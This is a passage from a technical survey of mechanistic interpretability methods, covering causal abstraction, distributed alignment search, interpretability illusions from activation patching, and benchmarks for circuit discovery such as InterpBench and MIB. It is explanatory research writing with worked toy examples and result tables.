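*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. One might expect it to move around a circle of months, because its activations arrange the months that way.

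They used DAS to find separate directions for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, all at the last token of the prompt. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". Swapping the starting month or the number to add worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for the answer reached 100%. The results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums were very similar, which suggests that the same MLP does the calculation in all four tasks.

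Moving around a circle would involve the same three variables in each task, so Feucht and colleagues also swapped activations between tasks. When they copied the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama usually said "February", about as reliably as it answers comparable questions without intervention. Copying from a question about months into a sum made Llama output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where it said 114 instead of 14. It never output a month.

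The strongest evidence came from questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, yet the copied activations produced different numbers. A calculation that went around a circle of 12 would not need to distinguish them. This account could also explain some of Llama's mistakes, because Llama had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. When it gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation still produced the right sum, here 30, in 63% of interventions.

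This is stronger evidence than a high IIA within one task, because Feucht and colleagues trained DAS on each task separately and did not optimize it for swaps between tasks. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. These neurons represent a sum by its position in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. The position in the cycle of 10 gives the sum's last digit. Setting these positions directly could change the month Llama gave only when the researchers amplified the signal to ten times its normal strength, so later layers probably use other information too.

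### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm holds

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. A score of 78% could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to tell these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
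3. Link two inputs if swaps between them, in both directions, have the predicted results. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, which tests whether the group reflects a real difference between inputs.

In the third step, Li and colleagues return to the 2020 search for consistent groups, but use the groups to improve the algorithm. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (a AND b) OR c, where a, b and c are simple comparisons between parts of the input. Aligning one location in layer 7 with the final answer gave an IIA of about 78%. In nearly all inputs in the consistent group, "a AND b" was false, which makes the final answer equal to c, so the location probably held only c.

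A short calculation supports this. Suppose the location holds c, and a, b and c are independent and each true half the time. A swap then gives the predicted answer whenever c is true in the source. When c is false, it does so only if "a AND b" has the same value in both inputs:

IIA = ½ + ½ × [(¼)² + (¾)²] ≈ 81%

This is close to the observed score, even though the location does not hold the final answer. Li and colleagues then added "a AND b" to the algorithm as a separate variable and found an almost perfect alignment for it elsewhere in layer 7. They repeated the procedure on a weaker alignment in layer 5 and identified "a" as another variable.

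Li and colleagues also report a high IIA on the remaining inputs, where "a AND b" was true. This means little because the final answer is "true" for all of those inputs, so swaps among them should never change it.

### Other methods as special cases

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that most intervention methods test some high-level causal model, even if the researchers using them never write it down.

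| Method | Place in the theory |
|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour alone | A model with two variables, input and output |
| Causal mediation analysis | A chain of three variables: input, mediator, output |
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention |
| Path patching | Interchange interventions that use values from earlier ones |
| Concept erasure, circuit ablation, causal scrubbing | A model in which two variables affect a third |
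| DAS, sparse autoencoders | A change of coordinates that gives new variables to intervene on |

Causal abstraction covers several intervention methods, including causal tracing and steering. The framework makes it easier to see how much an experiment has tested. For example, finding an indirect effect supports a causal chain of three variables but doesn't show what the middle variable represents.

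In the article, Geiger and colleagues also extend the theory to interventions that change part of a unit's value and keep the rest, as the rotated swaps in DAS do. Standard interventions replace everything that determines a variable, so they cannot isolate a quantity spread over units that also carry other information.

They prove that every alignment consists of three operations, which a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers can illustrate. It has three hidden units, and its output is half their sum:

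h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = x₁ + x₂

The first operation leaves out h₃ and lets the output depend on the inputs directly. The second merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable. The third ignores the exact values of this variable and keeps only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The result is a simple algorithm that checks which number is larger and returns it.

Describing every method in the same terms does not strengthen the evidence they provide. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the theory still has no unified formalism, and that there is no agreement on which of several definitions suits which situation. Their own, more general account includes a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each step of the algorithm must correspond to particular components of the network, but they leave open how often typical examples meet this standard.

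### What it means to compute something

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. An early answer required only that some mapping exist from the system's physical states to the steps of the computation. Critics objected that this is too easy to satisfy. For example, someone could label two successive states of a wall warming in the sun "2 + 3" and "5", even though the wall is not doing arithmetic.

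The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must match the structure of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this more precise by requiring the computation to be a causal abstraction of the system. The mapping must then hold for what would happen under interventions as well as for what did happen. A network that performs addition passes this test, but the labels on the wall fail it because they provide no way to change the "2" to a "4" and get "7". The argument assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers deny.

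Researchers must still decide which mappings to allow. Suppose a circuit takes two pairs of inputs and outputs true when the values match in both pairs or in neither. In one version, one part checks the first pair, another checks the second, and a third compares the results. In another version, part D₁ checks the first pair, part D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No single part checks the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, so replacing D₂ with a new variable that compares the two makes the second circuit identical to the first.

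If every such mapping counts, the second circuit carries out a check that none of its parts performs, and a neural network might represent far more than anyone would want to claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach this problem. By that standard, there is fairly good reason to think the comparisons found in Alpaca are real, because the same alignment worked for new price ranges and new answer words.

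## Do learned interventions find the network's variables or create them?

DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in a network's activations along which swapping values between inputs makes the output change as a chosen algorithm predicts. The search can select any direction that lowers the error, including directions that play no part in the network's normal processing. A high score may therefore mean that the search found one of the network's variables, or that the swap created a new one.

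### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the second possibility can arise in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is 0 for every input, though any other value would change the output. Patching h₂ from one run into another therefore has no effect.

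To patch along a direction v of length 1, an experimenter changes the base activation only along v:

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v be (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. They differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input.

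| Part exchanged | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs. Patching the mixture passes that difference to the dormant unit, which changes the output. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the mixture carries x just as h₃ does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch works through a route that is inactive when the network runs normally.

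MLP layers have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected from the layer's output.

### A direction that does more than its layer

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position to avoid, and the name movers, which read that signal. Earlier experiments, however, had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions that would switch the model's information about the order of the names, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both on sentences with new names and templates.

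| Part exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Model switches to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

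Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The same removal weakened the residual stream direction much less. The residual stream direction was also similar to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78), as one would expect if those heads use it.

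Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence for an illusion, since random weights contain no learned information about names. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The same algebra applies to ROME's rank-one edits. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated these edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work through a dormant route in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at nearly every layer. For Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is to conclude from a successful edit that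 the layer stores the fact. They do not consider the edit illusory, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first show that removing a direction's disconnected part can make even h₃, the unit that carries x, look illusory. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Adding the disconnected part to the hidden state leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of h₃'s effect remains.

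The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixture of h₁ and h₂, which makes the mixture look more genuine than h₃. These figures depend on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that stretching it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the result for h₃ even worse, but it restores the full effect for both h₃ and the mixture. Either way, the test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network. The network is an extreme case because it has only one output, but it shows that the test is unreliable as a definition of an illusion.

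Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a real variable spread over many neurons will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing in training stops activations from varying with the input in directions that later weights ignore.

They next argue that a change of coordinates gives an equally accurate description of the network. After a rotation that makes the mixture a coordinate of its own, the network computes y = x − x + x, and the mixture supplies one of the copies of x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. But they argue that a similar redescription of a transformer would have to combine an MLP layer with the residual stream, although experiments suggest that different components do different jobs.

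Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction switched the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they think the search failed to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half while the model's behaviour barely changes, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters, and three like it would change the answer.

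The criticism is stronger for the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. It is unsurprising that some direction can make a model give one particular answer.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues call a direction illusory if it affects the answer only when someone intervenes, whereas Wu and colleagues regard such a dormant route as "latent causal structure", a real property of the network that good methods should be able to find. Their view is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a network could be made to do. But a route explains how GPT-2 normally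 chooses a name only if it is active in normal use, and the result with random weights shows that a patch can succeed without establishing that.

### States the network never enters by itself

Every input to the toy network produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), so no input can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many common interventions produce states outside a network's normal range. They call these states harmless if they do not affect the claim under test, and pernicious if they activate hidden pathways or dormant behaviour that make the claim misleading.

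Patching the toy network can produce both harmless and pernicious departures from its normal states. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce, but this state is harmless because it differs from the normal state (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output. Patching the mixture activates h₂, which is pernicious if the claim is that the mixture normally carries x. The size of the departure doesn't show which kind it is here, because the harmless state is 2.8 units from the nearest normal state and the pernicious one only 2.4.

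Unusual states in deletion experiments mostly make a component look more important than it is. They are harder to recognise as a problem in a learned swap, because they can produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted.

Grant and colleagues reduced both kinds of departure by adding a penalty for leaving the normal range along the directions that matter, but they tried this only in simple settings. They could not find a general way to tell which departures are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is hard. In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason, so a method for telling them apart can't be checked against known answers.

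### Any algorithm in any network

DAS only rotates activations before swapping parts of them, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that does the task. The proof covers swaps of values that inputs can produce, and it needs five assumptions:

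- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if there are infinitely many, as with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

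Because no two inputs share an activation, a sufficiently complicated map can assign each input's activation whatever value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Such a map works like an enormous lookup table, so the algorithm may be in the map rather than in the network.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps using small reversible neural networks. For the indirect object task, they chose an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. They also reached more than 80% on an untrained version of the small network that judges whether two pairs match.

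#### Does restricting the map solve the problem?

One response is to allow only rotations, on the assumption that networks represent information along straight directions. The theorem then no longer applies. Tests on Pythia-410M also support this restriction. The model began to learn the name task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complicated map had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning. The IIA for rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, so it depended at least partly on what the model had learned.

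Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but cannot justify it formally, and they cite studies in which networks represent information nonlinearly. Rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation may have learned part of the task. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, a single direction is enough to produce the illusion, so restricting the map to rotations cannot prevent it.

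Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated map's IIA was low. The search on an untrained copy of Alpaca had failed in the same way. These results are good evidence that such tests can expose a lookup table. But the tests cannot rule out a dormant route, because Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect on names and templates that were not used to find it.

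Researchers could also prefer simple maps to complicated ones, but they would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The same question arose in research on probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody settled it.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Intervening on a learned direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state that contains it, which is another sign that the method may be adding something to what the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Copying the whole state involves no training, so they use its effect as a measure of what the network itself does at that site.

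Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, the approximation that attribution patching also uses, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If perpendicular directions together make up the whole state, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

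For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The effect of the whole state is 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This second case has the same form as Makelov and colleagues' illusion, which combines a difference that does not affect the output with a direction that the inputs do not change.

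The halfway direction always has the largest effect for a single pair of inputs:

largest effect = ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

In the toy network, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the best direction would raise the output by about 8.3, from 1 to 9.3. The source input itself gives an output of only 5.

Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the predicted answer. Training therefore favours directions with large effects, even if the network could not produce such effects by itself.

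#### Changing only the training target

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, the last state before the output. Copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the reference is exact. They trained single directions on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. Training from the same initial directions with a squared error, which penalises effects that are too large as well as too small, brought the effect to within a median of 3.0% of the reference. This shows that the training target largely determines the size of the effect. The closer match does not show that the second set of directions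 is more faithful, because those directions were trained to match the reference.

They also compared learned directions with whole states at 18,221 sites inside six smaller models. Directions trained with cross-entropy had significantly larger effects at 16,489 of these sites. At 4,300 sites, the direction changed the output although copying the whole state, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

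Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Patching a direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state would not. Fixing attention at its original values removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

### What CausalGym's ranking shows

These results affect how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts published in 2024. It ranks seven methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's answers on 29 linguistic tasks. DAS ranked first, and its median score was two to three times the score for copying the whole state.

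Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that almost all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from producing larger effects at the same places, rather than from finding better places to intervene. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

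They also found that the released code mistakenly swapped the positions of the base and source tokens, which affected 19 tasks. With the error corrected, simple probes and differences between averages scored about as well as whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored higher than every other method.

The benchmark's conclusions about the models are better supported than its ranking of methods. One of its maps shows how a model handles words such as "ever", which need an earlier word such as "no". In Pythia-1B, the path inferred from this map matches the places where copying the whole state has the largest effect.

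### Comparing each effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for any learned effect:

1. Copy the whole state at the same site and measure the effect. Inside the network, also try copying it together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, in case the site matters only in combination.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
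3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs per pair of test inputs. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, mostly on a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". An effect of 1 is as large as the effect of replacing the whole input.

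| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the excess at "cherished" depends on attention, but none of it does at the readout, because no attention heads come after that point. The result at "very" is no evidence that the model uses that site, although someone who saw only the learned effect of 0.49 would probably think the model uses it.

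The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction is right. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would fail, because it had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). The illusory direction in their toy network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Whole-state patching can also miss two real signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but they acknowledge that it could explain why the MLP as a whole appears to do nothing. A researcher therefore also needs to identify which components write to a learned direction and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual-stream direction.

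## Tests against known mechanisms, and what each kind of experiment licenses

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 or Llama arrives at its answers, so some researchers have built networks that implement a chosen mechanism and tested intervention methods on them.

### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x". Its two steps become two components:

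1. An MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head gives equal weight to every token so far and averages their marks. The results are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares, so the location of each variable is known.

A method could do well on a compiled network and still fail on an ordinary one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that it never packs several features into the same dimensions. They used interchange interventions to train more realistic transformers to follow the compiled programs. With this training alone, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so they also swapped activations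 in those parts and penalised any resulting change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until every swap on the validation data had the intended result. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero could still change the output. Those parts may add a constant that later layers rely on, and swaps between inputs would leave that constant unchanged. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be exactly the ones the networks use, but they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

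### How the localisation methods rank

On these 16 networks, the search algorithm ACDC found the true connections significantly better than every rival except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. This may be because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they performed perfectly, which left very small gradients for the method to use.

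Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on ordinary language models as well. Each method scores every connection in a model. The benchmark's software then keeps the highest-scoring share k, replaces the rest with values from a contrasting prompt, and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

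Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every connection replaced. The main measure, circuit-model distance, is the average of |1 − f| over all sizes from k = 0 to k = 1, so 0 is best. Half of that range covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which are far too large for a person to interpret.

For one network with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could instead measure how often a method scored a true connection higher than a false one. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

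| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, indirect objects (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
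| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Training a mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

Mueller and colleagues judged integrated gradients over inputs the best method on average. The last row comes from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues organised around the benchmark and reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Another successful entry dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the ranking depended on the measure. Averaging four methods did best on the benchmark's second measure, the average of f itself, scoring 2.43 on GPT-2 small against 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. A value above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer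 more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against that answer.

A newer method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores about as well as the attribution methods. The methods have little room left to improve on the indirect object task, but their scores still differ on the science questions.

### How far success on built networks carries over

InterpBench's networks are very small, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues defend them as a minimum standard, arguing that a method which can't find the right circuit there won't find it in a large language model. Benchmark scores from Mueller and colleagues make this less certain. Patching each connection did worse than random scoring on the known circuit, yet on GPT-2 small its circuits were the closest to the model's behavior of any method in their table. Mueller and colleagues say they may have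 used too few examples because the method is so slow. The two scores also measure different things, since the GPT-2 score shows only that a circuit behaves like the model, not that its connections are the true ones.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms*, tested whether faithfulness at least identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it gave the model's answer more often on new prompts (or, for the task on years, a correct answer). They measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's probabilities matched the model's. The circuits came from four automated methods, including ACDC.

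| Replacement for excluded connections | Worse circuit scored higher, pretrained models | Worse circuit scored higher, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 18.0% of pairs | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Faithfulness was therefore less reliable on pretrained models than on built ones, although the tasks and models also differed. With values from other prompts, most of the mistakes on pretrained models were small, and the wrongly preferred circuits matched 1 to 2 percentage points fewer answers on average. Zeroing could be much more misleading. In a separate test without a search method, Geng and colleagues made circuits of equal size by swapping some connections in a published circuit that compares years. With zeroing, the worse of two such circuits scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs it gave 25.5 percentage points fewer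 correct answers on average. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the remaining components. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 wrongly ranked pairs, so the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. However, they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result does not measure how often a typical restoration would correct the ranking.

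### Tasks with agreed variables

When researchers cannot choose a model's mechanism, they can still agree on variables that a good method should separate. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes RAVEL, a dataset about the countries, continents and languages of cities. To isolate the continent in an activation for Paris, a method has to find the part of the activation to replace with the same part from a run on Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but give the same answers as before about its country and language.

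The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For continents in Llama-3.1, copying the whole activation averaged 53% across layers, because it changes all three attributes together. Selecting features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many rarely active features, gave 64%, selecting the activation's ordinary dimensions gave 68%, and DAS gave 75%. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the variable in question, while the other methods only select from existing units.

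Two later methods added nonlinear functions to DAS and reached 84% and 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The simpler method did as well as the more flexible one, so flexibility alone probably does not explain the gain, but we cannot tell from the scores whether either method found the variable or learned it.

Another of the benchmark's variables is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If the model adds 17 and 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42. No method got above 65% on this in any layer of Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable. That is plausible for Llama, because Feucht and colleagues found that it represents sums by their positions in repeating cycles. A low score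 on one of the benchmark's variables can therefore result from a wrong hypothesis about the model instead of a weak method.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is not necessarily the mechanism behind it, even in a network built around a known circuit. For one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find 30 different circuits of the same size as the true one. On average, these circuits gave the same answer as the network 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the true circuit.

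Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At least two simple algorithms do this:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its units as logic gates that fits their activations, which gave about 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in all. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where every swap had the predicted result. They found 159 of these perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

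As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, which is counted separately. XOR also has only two binary inputs, which gives researchers few cases to tell explanations apart. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

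Passing these tests doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would pass. One reply is that it doesn't need to be. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Explanations can also coexist because they serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing both. Two of their explanations could still both be true, since a network may compute the same thing in two places. Researchers can sometimes check this by deleting a unit that only one explanation uses. Choosing the simplest explanation helps less, because many are equally simple and a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject an algorithm.

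### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things about every claim: the exact quantity they estimated, the interventions they used, and the rival hypotheses that the evidence does not rule out. They compare the last point to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. People can't tell the filings apart by looking at them or weighing them, but they can with a magnet. Similarly, which rival explanations remain for a network depends on which experiments people have tried.

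They use Pearl's three levels to grade the claims. In the case of a chatbot that refuses some requests, each level licenses a different conclusion:

- Association: a probe can read from this layer whether the model will refuse. It does not follow that the model uses this information.
- Intervention: changing the activations here changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This does not make the layer the only mechanism of refusal, or show that the change would work against new attempts to get round it.
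- Counterfactual: on this particular request, a certain change would have made the model refuse. It might not do so on another request.

Joshi and colleagues applied this grading to 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could read about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how the team interpreted common verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, although many researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can decode the information.

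The table lists the mistakes to watch for with each kind of intervention. A false positive wrongly suggests that a network normally uses something, and a false negative wrongly suggests that it does not.

| Intervention | Question it answers | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a component | Does the behaviour survive without it? | The replacement value disrupts later layers | Another component makes up for the loss |
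| Patching an activation | Does it carry a difference between two prompts that later layers can use? | The patch creates a state that never occurs normally | The component has the same value on both prompts, or works only with another |
| Testing a circuit | Are these connections enough for the behaviour? | An incomplete or alternative circuit scores well | The replaced signals disrupt a correct circuit |
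| Steering along a direction | Can this direction change the behaviour? | The change takes a route that is normally inactive | The effect fades in later layers |
| Editing weights | Can a change here alter the answer? | The edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere | The fact is there, but the method finds a poor edit |
| Swapping learned directions | Does this part act like a variable in the algorithm? | The search creates or inflates the effect | The network encodes the variable nonlinearly |

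### Error bounds for intervention scores

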